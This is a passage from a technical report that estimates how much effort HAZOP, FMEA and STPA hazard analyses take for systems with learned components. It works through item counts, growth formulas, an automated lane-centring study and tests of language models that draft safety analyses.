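One row of the worksheet covers the deviation "no action" in the flow of data from the camera. In this scenario, the robot briefly receives no images, drifts with the current and follows an erratic path. The suggested remedies include an acoustic guidance system as a second way of finding the dock. The published extracts contain 27 such rows, and the complete worksheets are longer.

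Qi and colleagues do not state who took part in the sessions or how long they lasted. At the previous section's pace of two nodes per session, Rausand's team would spend seven person-hours on each node, or 21 on the three system-level nodes and 77 on all eleven. The actual time could be very different, especially if a few researchers filled in the worksheets at their desks. Eight of the eleven nodes exist because the robot has a learned detector, so at any pace, the detector accounts for almost three quarters of the work if every node takes equally long.

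Even that covers only the robot's vision. In the full project, the robot also plans its movements with deep reinforcement learning, which Qi and colleagues left out for lack of space. They also did not finish the links between the levels. They propose connecting causes, threats and remedies in a network of probabilities, but regard its use in practice as an open challenge. Experts, the most expensive members of the team, would have to spend more hours estimating how likely each cause, threat or remedy is given the others.

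They suggest that analysts save effort by starting with the whole robot, then moving to the detector's life cycle, and stopping before the inside of the model if they have already found and dealt with every hazard. This assumes that remedies are easier at the higher levels, which is plausible for a robot that can keep its distance when its detections are uncertain, but less plausible for a system whose only source of information is the model.

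*Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Carter and colleagues, Journal of System Safety, 2023) proposes a separate "data hazard analysis", a qualitative examination of training data meant to reduce the risk of bad data producing a bad model. A company that added this to an analysis of the whole system would have to budget for both.

### Would a company spend more?

A company would probably need considerably more than 10 to 12 hours per scope, mainly because more people would have to take part. The lead analyst of the text-to-image study worked alone, but Rismani and colleagues recommend a team of experts from several disciplines, and suggest that several analysts could work separately and compare their lists. Five people working together for 11 hours would spend 55 person-hours. Two analysts working separately would spend twice the lead analyst's hours, plus the time needed to reconcile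 their lists.

Researchers who analyse their own examples also avoid many of the delays and disagreements of a real project. They choose the system, decide when the analysis is good enough and do not need a product manager's approval. An analyst in a company may have to wait two weeks for the only engineer who knows how a filter works, and that engineer may disagree with the diagram.

A notional system is easier to analyse because the analysts can fill gaps with assumptions. For example, the public demo of a text-to-image model may contain any number of classifiers that block prompts or pictures. Rismani and colleagues assumed there were two, which was reasonable for an illustration. A company analysing its own product would have to find out how many it has, who maintains each one and who last changed its threshold. But its analysts would not have to reconstruct the product from patents and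 manuals, as Jatho and colleagues did. Analysts of a notional system may therefore spend less time on detail but more on research, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

The studies were also narrow in scope. Jatho and colleagues examined the two or three control loops that interested them most. The lead analyst of the text-to-image study examined four of the six control actions in the first diagram. A partial analysis is sensible for a demonstration, and Google's engineers also analysed only part of their diagrams, but a company would have to justify every omission.

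The last step of STPA, identifying loss scenarios, may have been especially brief. In their guideline for practitioners, Rismani and colleagues say it is relatively easy to find two to five loss scenarios for each unsafe control action. At that rate, the nine unsafe control actions in the sepsis data would lead to 18 to 45 scenarios, and the 17 for the insulin pump would lead to 34 to 85. The published summaries contain four and seven. These counts are not fully comparable, because one scenario can explain several unsafe control actions and the four for sepsis are broad headings. However, engineers need specific scenarios to make changes, and writing them takes time.

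The published hours also leave out the work that follows the analysis. Rismani and colleagues produced safety requirements for the text-to-image generator but did not have to implement them, and their guideline treats developing requirements as a separate task. The worksheet for the underwater robot lists "acoustic guidance system" in a single cell, but somebody would have to buy or build the system, fit it to the robot and test it, which would probably cost far more than the HAZOP. This is arguably a cost of safety rather than of hazard analysis, but a manager who approves the analysis should expect it. Rismani and colleagues' guideline also advises analysts to update their work as the product changes, and the 10 to 12 hours cover only a first version.

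### How much of the effort was learning?

A first analysis also includes training that later ones by the same people can skip. In the Air Force case, teaching took between a fifth and a half of the time if the project lasted two weeks. The members of Jatho's teams worked with an expert, read a textbook and the STPA handbook, and watched training videos. Eight people took part in the two analyses, including the expert. If the other seven each spent 20 hours on training, which is only a guess, it took 140 person-hours before or during the analyses.

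The teams also had to adapt the method while using it. Rismani and colleagues had to decide what counts as a loss when a system generates images, and Qi and colleagues had to invent guide words. Others can now start from their templates and examples. Jatho and colleagues also offer their diagrams of the development process as a reference model so that others can build on them, and a developer of another facial recognition system could probably reuse much of them.

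However, this argument justifies only a small reduction in the one figure given in hours. The 10 to 12 hours cover carrying out STPA on one scope, so they presumably exclude the time the lead analyst spent learning the method. They may include some time for working out how to apply it to machine learning, but even if that took half of them, the saving would be only five or six hours. The Air Force's figure clearly includes learning, but the rest cannot be converted into person-hours without the size of the team.

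A company with trained staff might need roughly 45 person-hours for one scope and 135 for three. This assumes that a specialist spends 11 hours on each scope and four colleagues contribute three hours each, following Berger's advice that one person should do the writing. It also assumes 16 person-hours for gathering information, as in the hypothetical calculation for the interviews, and three hours for each of two reviewers. If the specialist and all four colleagues attend throughout, the totals rise to 77 and 231. These estimates are built on a single published figure and exclude training, remedies and updates. Even without those, 45 person-hours is about four times what the lead analyst spent on a scope.

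## How does the work grow as the system becomes more complex?

The estimate of 45 person-hours covers one scope of one product. A company that wants to analyse a bigger system needs to know whether twice as many parts will take twice the hours, four times the hours or far more. Teams do much of the work one item at a time: rows in an FMEA, deviations in a HAZOP, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios in an STPA. The time for that part of the work is roughly the number of items multiplied by the minutes each one takes, and a few simple formulas give the number of items.

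### Rows and deviations

An FMEA of N parts with m failure modes each has N × m rows. Fifty parts with four failure modes each give 200 rows, and a hundred such parts give 400. Assuming each row takes ten minutes to discuss, 200 rows take about 33 hours.

The number stays this low because each row of the table considers one failure and assumes everything else works. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) criticises the method for this, because the table omits any accident that requires two failures at once.

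A team could also analyze pairs of failures in different parts. Fifty parts form 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs, and if each part has four failure modes, each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, for a total of 19,600. For N parts with m failure modes each, the total is N(N − 1)/2 × m². At ten minutes per combination, the analysis would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. A hundred parts would give 79,200 combinations, so doubling the parts doubles the single-failure rows but roughly quadruples the pairs. Combinations of three failures among the original fifty parts number more than 1.2 million. Engineers who need to consider combinations can instead use fault tree analysis, which leaves out the harmless ones.

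The maximum number of combinations in a HAZOP is the number of nodes × parameters per node × guide words. Twenty nodes with five parameters each and the seven basic guide words give 700 combinations, and each additional node adds 35. At the hypothetical pace of two nodes per session, Rausand's team would have 20 hours of meetings to cover all 700, or less than two minutes for each. That is realistic only if the study leader has removed most of the senseless combinations beforehand, as IEC recommends.

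### Twenty control actions

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that the number of items in an STPA analysis can grow exponentially. Their example is a small system with five components and 20 control actions. Analysts ask four questions about each control action, which gives 80 candidate unsafe control actions. If each of those has loss scenarios of four types, the team has to write 320 scenarios. Raeisdanaei and colleagues consider this a great deal of work for such a small system, and they offer a tool in which a language model drafts the items.

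Raeisdanaei and colleagues' arithmetic is right, but the growth is linear. Each new control action adds four candidates and 16 scenarios, however many control actions the system already has. Doubling the control actions from 20 to 40 therefore doubles the totals, to 160 candidates and 640 scenarios. The total would grow exponentially only if each new control action multiplied it by a fixed factor. The calculation instead multiplies the number of control actions by four twice, whatever the size of the system.

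The figure of 320 may also be too high. Some loss scenarios explain why the system would fail to carry out a command properly, and these belong to the original control action rather than to an unsafe one. If two of the four scenario types apply to each of the 80 unsafe control actions and the other two to each of the 20 control actions, the total is 160 + 40 = 200, which also grows linearly with the number of control actions.

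In real analyses, the number of unsafe control actions per control action can be lower or higher than four. Berger's worked example, a driverless machine that carries goods around an industrial site, has three for each of two control actions. Rismani and colleagues found 17 for four control actions of the insulin pump and 22 for four control actions in the preparation of image data. The ratio can exceed four because one question can have several answers. For example, a command may be unsafe in one way when the road is icy and in another when a lorry is close behind.

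### Connections between parts

The work depends on the number of control actions, which depends on how densely the components are connected. Raeisdanaei and colleagues, however, describe their example as small because it has five components.

Commands run downwards in an STPA diagram. In the sparsest case, every box except the top one has a single controller, so a diagram with N boxes has N − 1 links. In the densest case, every box commands every box below it, which gives N(N − 1)/2 links. The following table assumes one control action per link and four candidate unsafe control actions per control action.

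| Boxes | Control actions, sparse | Candidates, sparse | Control actions, dense | Candidates, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 10 | 40 |
| 10 | 9 | 36 | 45 | 180 |
| 20 | 19 | 76 | 190 | 760 |
| 40 | 39 | 156 | 780 | 3,120 |

Doubling the number of boxes roughly doubles the work in a sparse system and roughly quadruples it in a dense one, as it does for pairs of failures in an FMEA. Quadratic growth of this kind is much faster than linear growth but far slower than exponential growth.

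Five components can have at most ten downward links, so the example with 20 control actions, or commands, must average two commands per link if it uses all ten links, or five if it uses only four. That is an unusually large number of commands for such a small system. A company can therefore estimate its workload better by counting the commands in a first sketch than by counting components.

### Contexts multiply

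In STPA, the number of contexts to check for each command grows exponentially with the number of variables that define a context. Opening a train's doors, for example, is safe at a platform but dangerous between stations, so the analyst has to consider each context separately. In Thomas's systematic method, the analyst chooses the variables, lists the values each can have, and makes a table with a row for every combination.

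For the command to open the train doors, Thomas uses three variables: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is aligned with a platform. Each has two values, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. To examine when it would be dangerous not to open the doors, he adds a fourth variable, whether someone is in the doorway, which doubles the number of contexts to 16.

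With k variables that have v values each, there are v^k contexts for each control action. Six variables with three values each give 3^6 = 729 contexts. In the emergency braking system, these variables could be the light, the weather, the road surface, the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle behind and the type of road user ahead. A seventh would bring the total to 2,187. If all 20 control actions in the earlier example had six such variables, asking the four questions in every context would take 20 × 729 × 4 = 58,320 checks, compared with 80 candidates by the simple count. At one minute each, the checks would take 972 hours.

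Analysts can avoid this growth by not writing out the table. Berger tells them to consider all the operating and environmental conditions they have identified and write down the combinations that make a command unsafe. An analyst who does this for the braking command might record four contexts and never consider the other 725. The work then grows roughly in proportion to the number of control actions, but nobody knows how many dangerous contexts the analyst overlooked.

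The full table is complete only for the variables in it. Thomas points out that his procedure generates harmless combinations as well as the hazardous ones, so engineers only need to delete combinations, never add them. This is true if they chose the right variables. If the first train table had left out the emergency variable, it would have had four contexts instead of eight, and nothing in it would have prompted anyone to ask about a fire.

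Choosing the variables is harder when a component learns from data. Engineers may not discover that an umbrella or a reflective jacket matters until the braking system's detector misses someone with one in a test. Adding that variable multiplies the size of the table again, so they cannot know its final size at the start.

### One lane-centring system, three methods

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) provides real counts to compare with these formulas. It applies HAZOP, FMEA and STPA to a generic system that detects lane markings and steers a car to keep it in its lane. The Volpe Center, a government transport research centre, carried out the study for NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator.

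| Method | Starting point | Items to consider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 24 functions, 7 guide words | 168 combinations | 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard |
| FMEA | 13 subsystems and components | 53 failure modes | 211 potential faults that could cause them |
| STPA | 6 control actions in 50 contexts | Up to 450 table cells | 48 unsafe control actions |

The HAZOP produced nearly as many malfunctions as its formula predicts. The analysts applied seven guide words to each of 24 functions, rather than to combinations of nodes and parameters, which gives 168. They identified 153 malfunctions, 9% fewer. The number varied more for individual functions. "Activate the system" produced only four, while detecting the road environment produced ten because one guide word can have several meanings. Forty of the 153 malfunctions turned out to be harmless, but the analysts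 still had to consider them. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018) lists one in which the car checks the driver's attention more often than intended.

The FMEA averages about four failure modes per part, the same as the example with fifty parts, but the number varies widely, and the control module alone has 16. Analyzing pairs of failure modes in different parts would have meant considering 1,211 combinations instead of 53 single failure modes. Becker and colleagues completed only the first four of seven FMEA steps because they had no specific design whose safeguards they could judge. A carmaker would have to complete the other three.

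In the STPA, the analysts chose two context variables for the steering command: whether the adjustment moves the car towards its intended path, and what other vehicle systems are requesting. These have two and four possible values, which gives eight contexts. Engaging and disengaging the system have 18 contexts each, and the driver's three control actions have two each, so there are 50 contexts in total. The analysts used six guide words, three of which have two directions, such as "too long" and "too short", so the published example table has nine columns. If the other tables have the same columns, the analysts had 450 cells to consider. They then merged the entries into 48 unsafe control actions, or eight per control action, which is twice what the simple formula predicts.

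The number of contexts stayed manageable because the analysts never used more than three variables for a control action. The steering command has no variable for speed, visibility or the curve of the road. Adding these, with three values each, would have increased its contexts from eight to 216.

Finding the causes probably involved more items than any earlier stage. The published STPA literature had 17 guide words for causes, and Becker and colleagues expanded the list to 26. Applying all 26 to each of 48 unsafe control actions gives 1,248 combinations, whereas four scenarios per action gives 192. Many combinations will not apply, but others will need more than one entry. For example, the appendices divide "external disturbances" to a sensor into nine causes, including cosmic rays and organic growth.

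The study covers 16 months, from July 2015 to October 2016, but Becker and colleagues report no hours, so the counts can't show which method took the most work. An analyst may dismiss a harmless malfunction in seconds but need a long discussion with the steering engineers about one unsafe control action. The number of results is also hard to predict from the apparent size of a system. The lane-centring study led to five safety goals and 73 safety requirements. A similar study of accelerator and throttle control, summarised in NHTSA's *Research & Evaluation*, also produced five safety goals but 204 requirements.

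For machine learning, the most important limit is that Becker and colleagues considered only malfunctions of the electronics. They excluded perception failures and poor lighting, so their counts leave out cases where a camera works perfectly but a crack in the road is mistaken for a lane marking. They say that such cases need additional analysis. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) later examined this kind of hazard for an automated highway driving system. A company whose lane detector is a neural network would have to pay for both kinds of analysis.

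### Fewer boxes

Supporters of STPA can reply that analysts choose how many boxes to draw. Holthaus compares two kinds of diagram at Google. A dataflow diagram shows how data moves between pieces of software, and his example, which he calls relatively simple, has 33 boxes and a tangle of arrows. A typical control structure has only 10 to 15 boxes, even though the software may have millions of lines of code.

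A control structure with few boxes can be enough to find a real problem. One from a Google analysis had only four. As soon as the engineers had drawn it, they saw that one controller received no feedback from another and so lacked the information it needed for its decisions. Four boxes have at most six downward links, which gives 24 candidates if each link carries one command and each command has four candidates. On the same assumptions, 33 boxes could have 528 links and 2,112 candidates.

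Abstraction therefore limits the count, and Google's experience shows that the results can still be useful. But the count depends as much on how the analysts draw the system as on the system itself. The formula gives the same count for a diagram of fifteen boxes whether they represent ten thousand lines of code or ten million.

Engineers still have to do some of the work in the last step, when they explain why a box would give an unsafe command. Holthaus says that this narrows their search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred. For conventional software, that greatly reduces the work, because an engineer can read a few hundred lines. Drawing a box for a neural network is just as easy, but the network has no corresponding passage of code to read, so explaining why it would give an unsafe command is much harder.

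Analysts can also leave a box they need out of the diagram. In one Google outage, a piece of software acted on bad data and scheduled an unsafe action for 30 days later. Indicators showed that the action was coming, but no engineer was monitoring them. A diagram that includes the engineers would reveal the missing feedback, but a simpler one of the software alone would not. The analyst of the sepsis alarm took a similar risk by leaving out nurses and parents.

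Other problems depend on details inside the boxes of a control structure. Holthaus mentions the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself on its first flight after one piece of software passed a floating-point number to another that treated it as a 16-bit integer. A control structure would show this transfer as a single labelled arrow between two boxes. A careful analyst would ask what happens if the information is wrong, but would need to look inside both boxes to discover that this error will occur.

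The lane-centring study shows that the length of an analysis also depends on which parts of the system are treated as closed boxes. Its FMEA lists 22 potential faults for the lane detection sensors but only one for the whole steering system, because the analysts treated steering as a closed box that works properly. This shortened the lane-centring analysis, but steering still had to be analysed in a separate Volpe report.

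### Refining, ranking and merging

Berger suggests starting with a coarse diagram and adding detail only where the scope requires it. She cites an analysis of an autonomous ship whose first diagram shows the ship as one controller. The ship contains systems for navigation, machinery and situational awareness, among others, but the analysts added detail only to the part that supervises risk, because that was their interest.

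Splitting only some of a diagram's boxes into smaller ones can greatly reduce the work. Suppose a diagram has 12 boxes, each of which could be split into six. In a sparse system with one command per link, the coarse diagram has 11 control actions and 44 candidates. Splitting two boxes gives 22 boxes and 84 candidates, and splitting all of them gives 72 boxes and 284 candidates.

The team may choose which boxes in the coarse diagram to examine in detail before it knows what they contain. It may also miss a connection between two boxes it leaves unexamined. In the braking system, for example, the detector and the braking controller might share a processor that slows down in a crowded street, delaying both. Because the diagram shows them as separate boxes, the team could wrongly conclude that the controller will pick up a delay in the detector. The team can reduce this risk by asking what the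 unexamined boxes share, such as power, processors and data, before moving on.

Ranking is another way to limit the work. A team can start with the worst losses and follow only the hazards that lead to them, or give each finding a risk score and deal with the highest-scoring findings first. Berger's guide ranks findings by Risk Priority Number, which in traditional FMEA is the product of scores from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection.

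Ranking by loss can hide how a minor loss can lead to a major one. A carmaker might analyze pedestrian deaths first and leave the annoyance of unnecessary braking for later. But drivers who get annoyed enough may switch the system off, and then it cannot brake for a pedestrian. Thomas gives a similar example from air traffic control, where a controller may disregard a collision warning after too many false alarms.

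Risk scores can put items in the wrong order. When the scores are multiplied, a fatal failure scored 10, 2 and 2 gets 40 points, while a moderate one scored 5, 4 and 4 gets 80. Thomas's more basic objection is that nobody has data on the probability that a requirement is flawed. Engineers should correct any flaw they know about, and they cannot score one they haven't found. This objection applies less to a learned detector, because engineers can measure how often it misses a person in a test set, but they still have no score for kinds of images that are not in the test set.

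Scoring the hazards also takes time. Becker and colleagues rated theirs under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems. Each rating combines the severity of the possible injury, how often the driving situation occurs and how easily people can avoid the harm. Ratings run from "quality management", the lowest, through grades A to D. The analysts combined four speeds, six road types, two kinds of manoeuvre and the presence or absence of pedestrians into 96 situations, and kept 48. With five hazards and six variants of automation, they had up to 1,440 ratings to consider.

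For a car with an attentive driver, excessive steering received a D and the other four hazards a B, which gave a useful ranking. For every car whose driver might not be paying attention, all five hazards received a D. The ratings therefore gave no reason to postpone dealing with any of the hazards in the more automated cars, where the driver is less able to correct a mistake.

Finally, analysts can merge contexts. When a variable makes no difference, Thomas writes "doesn't matter" in the table and replaces several rows with one. Becker and colleagues used an algorithm to merge contexts. For example, a car that fails to steer back towards its intended path can leave its lane whatever the other vehicle systems request, so one statement covers four contexts.

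Merging contexts shortens the list and saves work in the next step, but the analysts have to judge the contexts first. They can skip some cells altogether. If giving a command was unsafe in a context, Becker and colleagues did not ask whether giving it too early or for too long would also be unsafe, which removed seven of the nine cells in some rows.

Merging cases can hide an assumption. In one of Thomas's tables, opening the doors of a moving train is unsafe with or without an emergency, but the emergency case has a note that passengers can escape to the next car. In a shorter table, he merges the two cases and drops the note. An engineer who reuses the shorter table for a train with only one car would have no warning that the answer might be different.

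Berger merges entries less formally. In her example, she assumes that the entry for a drive command that never arrives also covers one that arrives too late. The consequences may be similar, but a broken radio link and a slow one have different causes and may need different remedies, so an analyst who merges such entries should separate them again when looking for causes.

### Opening the learned component

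Abstraction is normal practice when STPA is applied to systems that learn. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, searched for research that combines the two subjects and narrowed 144 papers down to 31 that did. In all 31, the smallest unit in the diagram was a whole component, so a neural network was a single box. Only two papers covered any of the development process, and the rest considered only the system in operation.

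This can make a learned system look simpler than the one it replaces. If a carmaker replaces separate programs for detection, planning and braking with a single network, the diagram has fewer boxes and links, and all the formulas give smaller numbers. But the car's behaviour is no simpler, and the engineers probably understand it less well.

Qi and colleagues propose an extended method called DeepSTPA, which breaks a learned component down by stage of development and by network layer. The stages are preparing the data or training environment, training the model, evaluating it and deploying it. Each layer processes the output of the layer before it. Yi Qi also led the HAZOP study of the underwater robot, which broke down a learned component in much the same way.

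The DeepSTPA paper uses the example of an emergency braking system that learned by reinforcement learning. It compares its analysis with an earlier, ordinary STPA of emergency braking, which had a simple control loop with sensors, a controller and actuators. From a loop like this, analysts can easily find that the learned component might fail to give the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA adds the developers and their decisions to the analysis. The new unsafe control actions include an incomplete reward function, where the formula that scores the software's choices during training leaves out a goal, and a wrong setting for the training process.

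A layer in the network might extract too little information from the image because its window is too large or moves in steps that are too big. The network's estimate of the value of its best action may also differ from the true value. Both problems can occur even when no part of the system is broken.

DeepSTPA also divides one of the four questions. Under "giving the command leads to a hazard", the analyst considers whether the command is wrong, invalid, incomplete or perturbed. If these four prompts replace the original question, the total rises from four to seven. A network that counts as one control action then gives seven candidates. If a hypothetical network has 50 layers and the output of each layer counts as a control action, it gives 350, before the analyst adds the developers' actions. The number of candidates grows linearly with the number of layers, but this single box now has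 more of them than the whole STPA of the lane-centring system.

Qi and colleagues rate the time and cost of DeepSTPA, their own method, as "high" and those of ordinary STPA as "low", but they give no hours or total counts. They also rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive. It does look for causes in more places, because its diagram contains more of them. It is less certain whether the extra findings are worth the time.

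The findings about layers are fairly general. Qi and colleagues list causes of error in the network's estimates, such as poor performance on new data and too little feedback during training, and remedies such as more varied training data and additional rewards. A developer of such a system would probably already know this. The layer diagram also doesn't show which pedestrians the finished network will miss, because that depends on what the layers learned together.

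The findings about development are easier to act on. A team can check whether the reward function covers every safety goal and name the person responsible for checking. These findings also require only a few more boxes in the diagram, since the number of development stages does not grow with the number of layers. A team with limited time would probably do better to analyse the training process in detail first and examine the layers only if a test result gives it a reason to.

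## How much of the work can software and language models take over?

Software can copy, link and format entries, which reduces the time an engineer spends on each item, and some programs also write the entries. The total saving depends on which of the seven cost categories a tool affects and how much checking its output requires.

### Spreadsheets, databases and generated tables

Teams commonly record an STPA in Word or Excel, according to Raeisdanaei and colleagues. A spreadsheet takes almost no money or effort to set up, because engineers already have the software and know how to use it. It speeds up recording but helps less with review. If an analyst deletes a hazard from one sheet, the unsafe control actions that refer to it remain in another, and somebody has to find them by hand.

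Dedicated software stores the entries as linked records. XSTAMPP, from the University of Stuttgart, does this for STPA, and an extension checks whether a program's code conforms to the results of the analysis. FMEA software keeps failure modes in a database, so a team can reuse the rows for a part it has analysed before. Raeisdanaei and colleagues found surprisingly few tools for STPA and wrote a free Python library. The analyst defines each hazard as an object with a system, an unsafe condition and a list of losses. Engineers can then attach the results to the software itself, for example so that a program stops with an error if one of its components has no safety responsibility. This saves time in recording and review, but safety engineers have to be comfortable writing Python.

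With model-based engineering tools, a company keeps one digital model of the system, and analysts refer to its components instead of drawing them again. Mylius mentions several such tools that support STPA, some of them through RAAML, a standard modelling language for risk. He suggests them for companies that want to use STPA beyond a first pilot, which makes sense given the work of setting them up. A company that already maintains a system model can get much of its control structure with little extra work, while one without a model would have to build it, keep it current and train people to use it.

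A program can also generate the context tables from the previous section. In Thomas's formal version of STPA, engineers supply the hazards, controllers, control actions, context variables and their values, and the program lists every combination. At an early stage nobody has a model of how the system will behave, so engineers still have to judge each row. For the braking command, the program would produce the table almost instantly, but engineers would then have to judge all 729 contexts.

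Once the engineers have filled in the answers, the program can write a formal requirement for each context, stating whether the controller must or must not give the command. It can also find conflicts, meaning contexts in which both giving and withholding the command are hazardous. During a fire on a moving train, for instance, opening the doors exposes passengers to a fall, but keeping them shut traps people with the fire. The engineers still have to think of a solution, such as a way through to the next carriage.

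| Tool | Work it reduces | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Recording | Almost none |
| STPA or FMEA software | Recording, review, later updating | Learning the program and entering the analysis |
| Model-based engineering tool | Modelling, review, later updating | Building a system model and training people to maintain it |
| Context-table generator | Listing cases for the analysis sessions, checking for conflicts | Defining hazards, commands, variables and values formally |

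These tools all leave people to decide what is dangerous and to find out how the system works. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, appear able to do some of both.

### Four ways to use a language model

In an early experiment, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried three ways of carrying out STPA with ChatGPT. The simplest was a single request that named the system and the method. In the second, experts prompted ChatGPT for one step at a time without examining its answers. In the most demanding, they studied every answer, added their own knowledge and wrote the next question accordingly. The researchers applied STPA to a car's emergency braking and to a system that adjusts electricity demand, and compared the results with published analyses by human experts.

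The single request produced some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the human experts had found. Both step-by-step versions found everything in the human analyses and more. The version with expert input found the most but also took the most time. The team rated time as low, medium or high based on the number of exchanges and the work between them, and did not report hours.

When the prompt listed the parts that an unsafe control action must have, the share of correct answers was about nine percentage points higher than with unguided prompts, so experts had less to delete. But ChatGPT also produced on average 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per command than it did with a general-purpose prompt template. ChatGPT has changed a great deal since 2023, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

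The Python library from Raeisdanaei and colleagues has a more integrated design. Engineers define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure themselves. The program sends all of this, including an image of the diagram, to OpenAI's GPT-4o with a few examples and prompts it to generate a chosen number of unsafe control actions. An engineer deletes the wrong ones and adds any that are missing. The program then uses the corrected list to generate loss scenarios with the model, and the engineer reviews them in the same way. A separate function uses the model to suggest links, such as which losses a hazard could lead to.

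*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, proposes using a language model from the first step of hazard analysis, to make the analysis practical for developers with no safety training. Its example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The researchers used GPT-4o to help list 20 groups with an interest in the app, such as users, developers and local businesses, and 145 losses those groups could suffer. From these, the model generated 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. It then merged similar hazards until 50 remained, with a person deciding how much detail to keep.

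Hong and colleagues also chose for themselves which three hazards to pursue. They received 10 to 15 suggested remedies for each and adopted, changed or combined the ones they considered worthwhile. They then drew the control structure and analysed one control action, a change to the app's language model or prompts. This analysis showed that their monitoring plan did not require anyone to make sure that the operator regularly looked at the dashboard, so they added automatic alerts and a person to check in with the operator every month.

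A more recent tool, described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), relies less on the model's thoroughness. A language model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely. Ordinary code then creates an empty slot for each of the four STPA questions about every control action, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. Further checks flag vague wording, unverified references to standards and missing links. If any check reports an error, the tool will not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written justification.

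Tetteh and colleagues call this "completeness by construction", but it covers only the control actions in the diagram. If the language model leaves the driver out of the diagram of the emergency braking system, the code creates no slots for the driver's override, and every check can still pass. Raeisdanaei and colleagues avoid this particular risk by having engineers draw the diagram, which takes more human work.

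### How good are the drafts?

Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested their program on an aircraft braking system, an example from the STPA handbook. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless and five incorrect. They judged 49 of 50 loss scenarios correct and useful.

The second result is less impressive than it looks because the prompt included hazards that the handbook uses to illustrate other systems, among them a satellite and a nuclear power plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned such hazards. One reads "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection." The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the paper's definition of an incorrect scenario includes one that doesn't pertain to the system or its environment. Raeisdanaei and colleagues reply, correctly, that a valid scenario can lead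 to a hazard without involving an unsafe control action, but that doesn't make satellite communication relevant to an aircraft's brakes. If the 22 are counted as not useful, the share of useful scenarios falls from 98% to 54%.

The model did better at suggesting links. For 75 pairs of hazards and losses from five handbook systems, it found every link that the handbook contains. It also proposed links that the handbook lacks, and some of these were real omissions. For example, the handbook does not link unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient with injury to a non-patient. Checking links is tedious for people and the answers are fairly easy to verify, so this may be a better use of a model than writing scenarios.

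*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) surveys 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, the written cases that a system is safe enough. Six tested whether a model could reproduce something a person had written. Graydon and Lehman, two NASA researchers, object that the examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have repeated what they had already seen. They also object that the examples were far smaller than a real safety case. Both objections apply to a test on the STPA handbook, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge the first.

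*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 anonymised cases from hazard analyses at industrial car projects, material that a model is less likely to have seen. In every case, the car applies drive force that nobody requested, but the manoeuvre, road, weather, speeds, nearby road users and other conditions vary. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, received the description of the situation and three solved examples. They had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, and then rate the case under ISO 26262, the standard that Becker and colleagues used for lane centring.

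The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly. They were much worse at describing how the malfunction would lead to harm in the particular situation. Their best score on this task was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another language model assigned these scores by comparing each answer with the engineers' version, and on a sample its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers. Wu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to details of the situation that the models left out.

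The models' ratings were also poor. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives each safety grade equal weight, and the highest plain accuracy was 53%. When the models had to write out their reasoning first, they underrated danger more often. They gave the lowest rating, "quality management", to 41% of the cases that engineers had graded A, B or C, compared with 15% without written reasoning. For grade C, the highest in the data, the share rose from 11% to 39%. A reviewer who concentrated on the cases a model had rated as serious would miss these underrated cases.

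Newer models may do better than these nine, and the cases cover a single malfunction, so the scores don't apply directly to other systems. But the scores do suggest that a company shouldn't judge a draft by how well it reads.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports other results second-hand. According to Siddique, about half the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced in a study by Charalampidou and colleagues needed expert correction. He also reports that in a test of four models on HAZOP, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. He writes that Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's answers, but Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite the same study as finding that less than half were correct. The two accounts may define a good answer differently.

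| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions, from Raeisdanaei and colleagues | GPT-4o | 78% correct and useful |
| Loss scenarios, from Raeisdanaei and colleagues | GPT-4o | 98% correct and useful, or 54% without those for other systems' hazards |
| Unsafe control actions, from Siddique, citing Charalampidou and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | About half needed correction |
| HAZOP scenarios, from Siddique | Four models | 19% to 37% valid |
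| Car safety ratings, from Wu and colleagues | Nine models | At best 53% correct |

### Expected savings and measured ones

These figures describe the quality of the output. A company deciding whether to buy a tool also needs to know how long engineers take with and without it, but most available statements about time are expectations. Hong and colleagues "expect" their approach to reduce the labour of hazard analysis. Raeisdanaei and colleagues say their program saves time and effort, but they measured only acceptance and linking. According to Siddique, some vendors and consultants claim to cut certification effort by 60% to 80%, a figure he treats as marketing.

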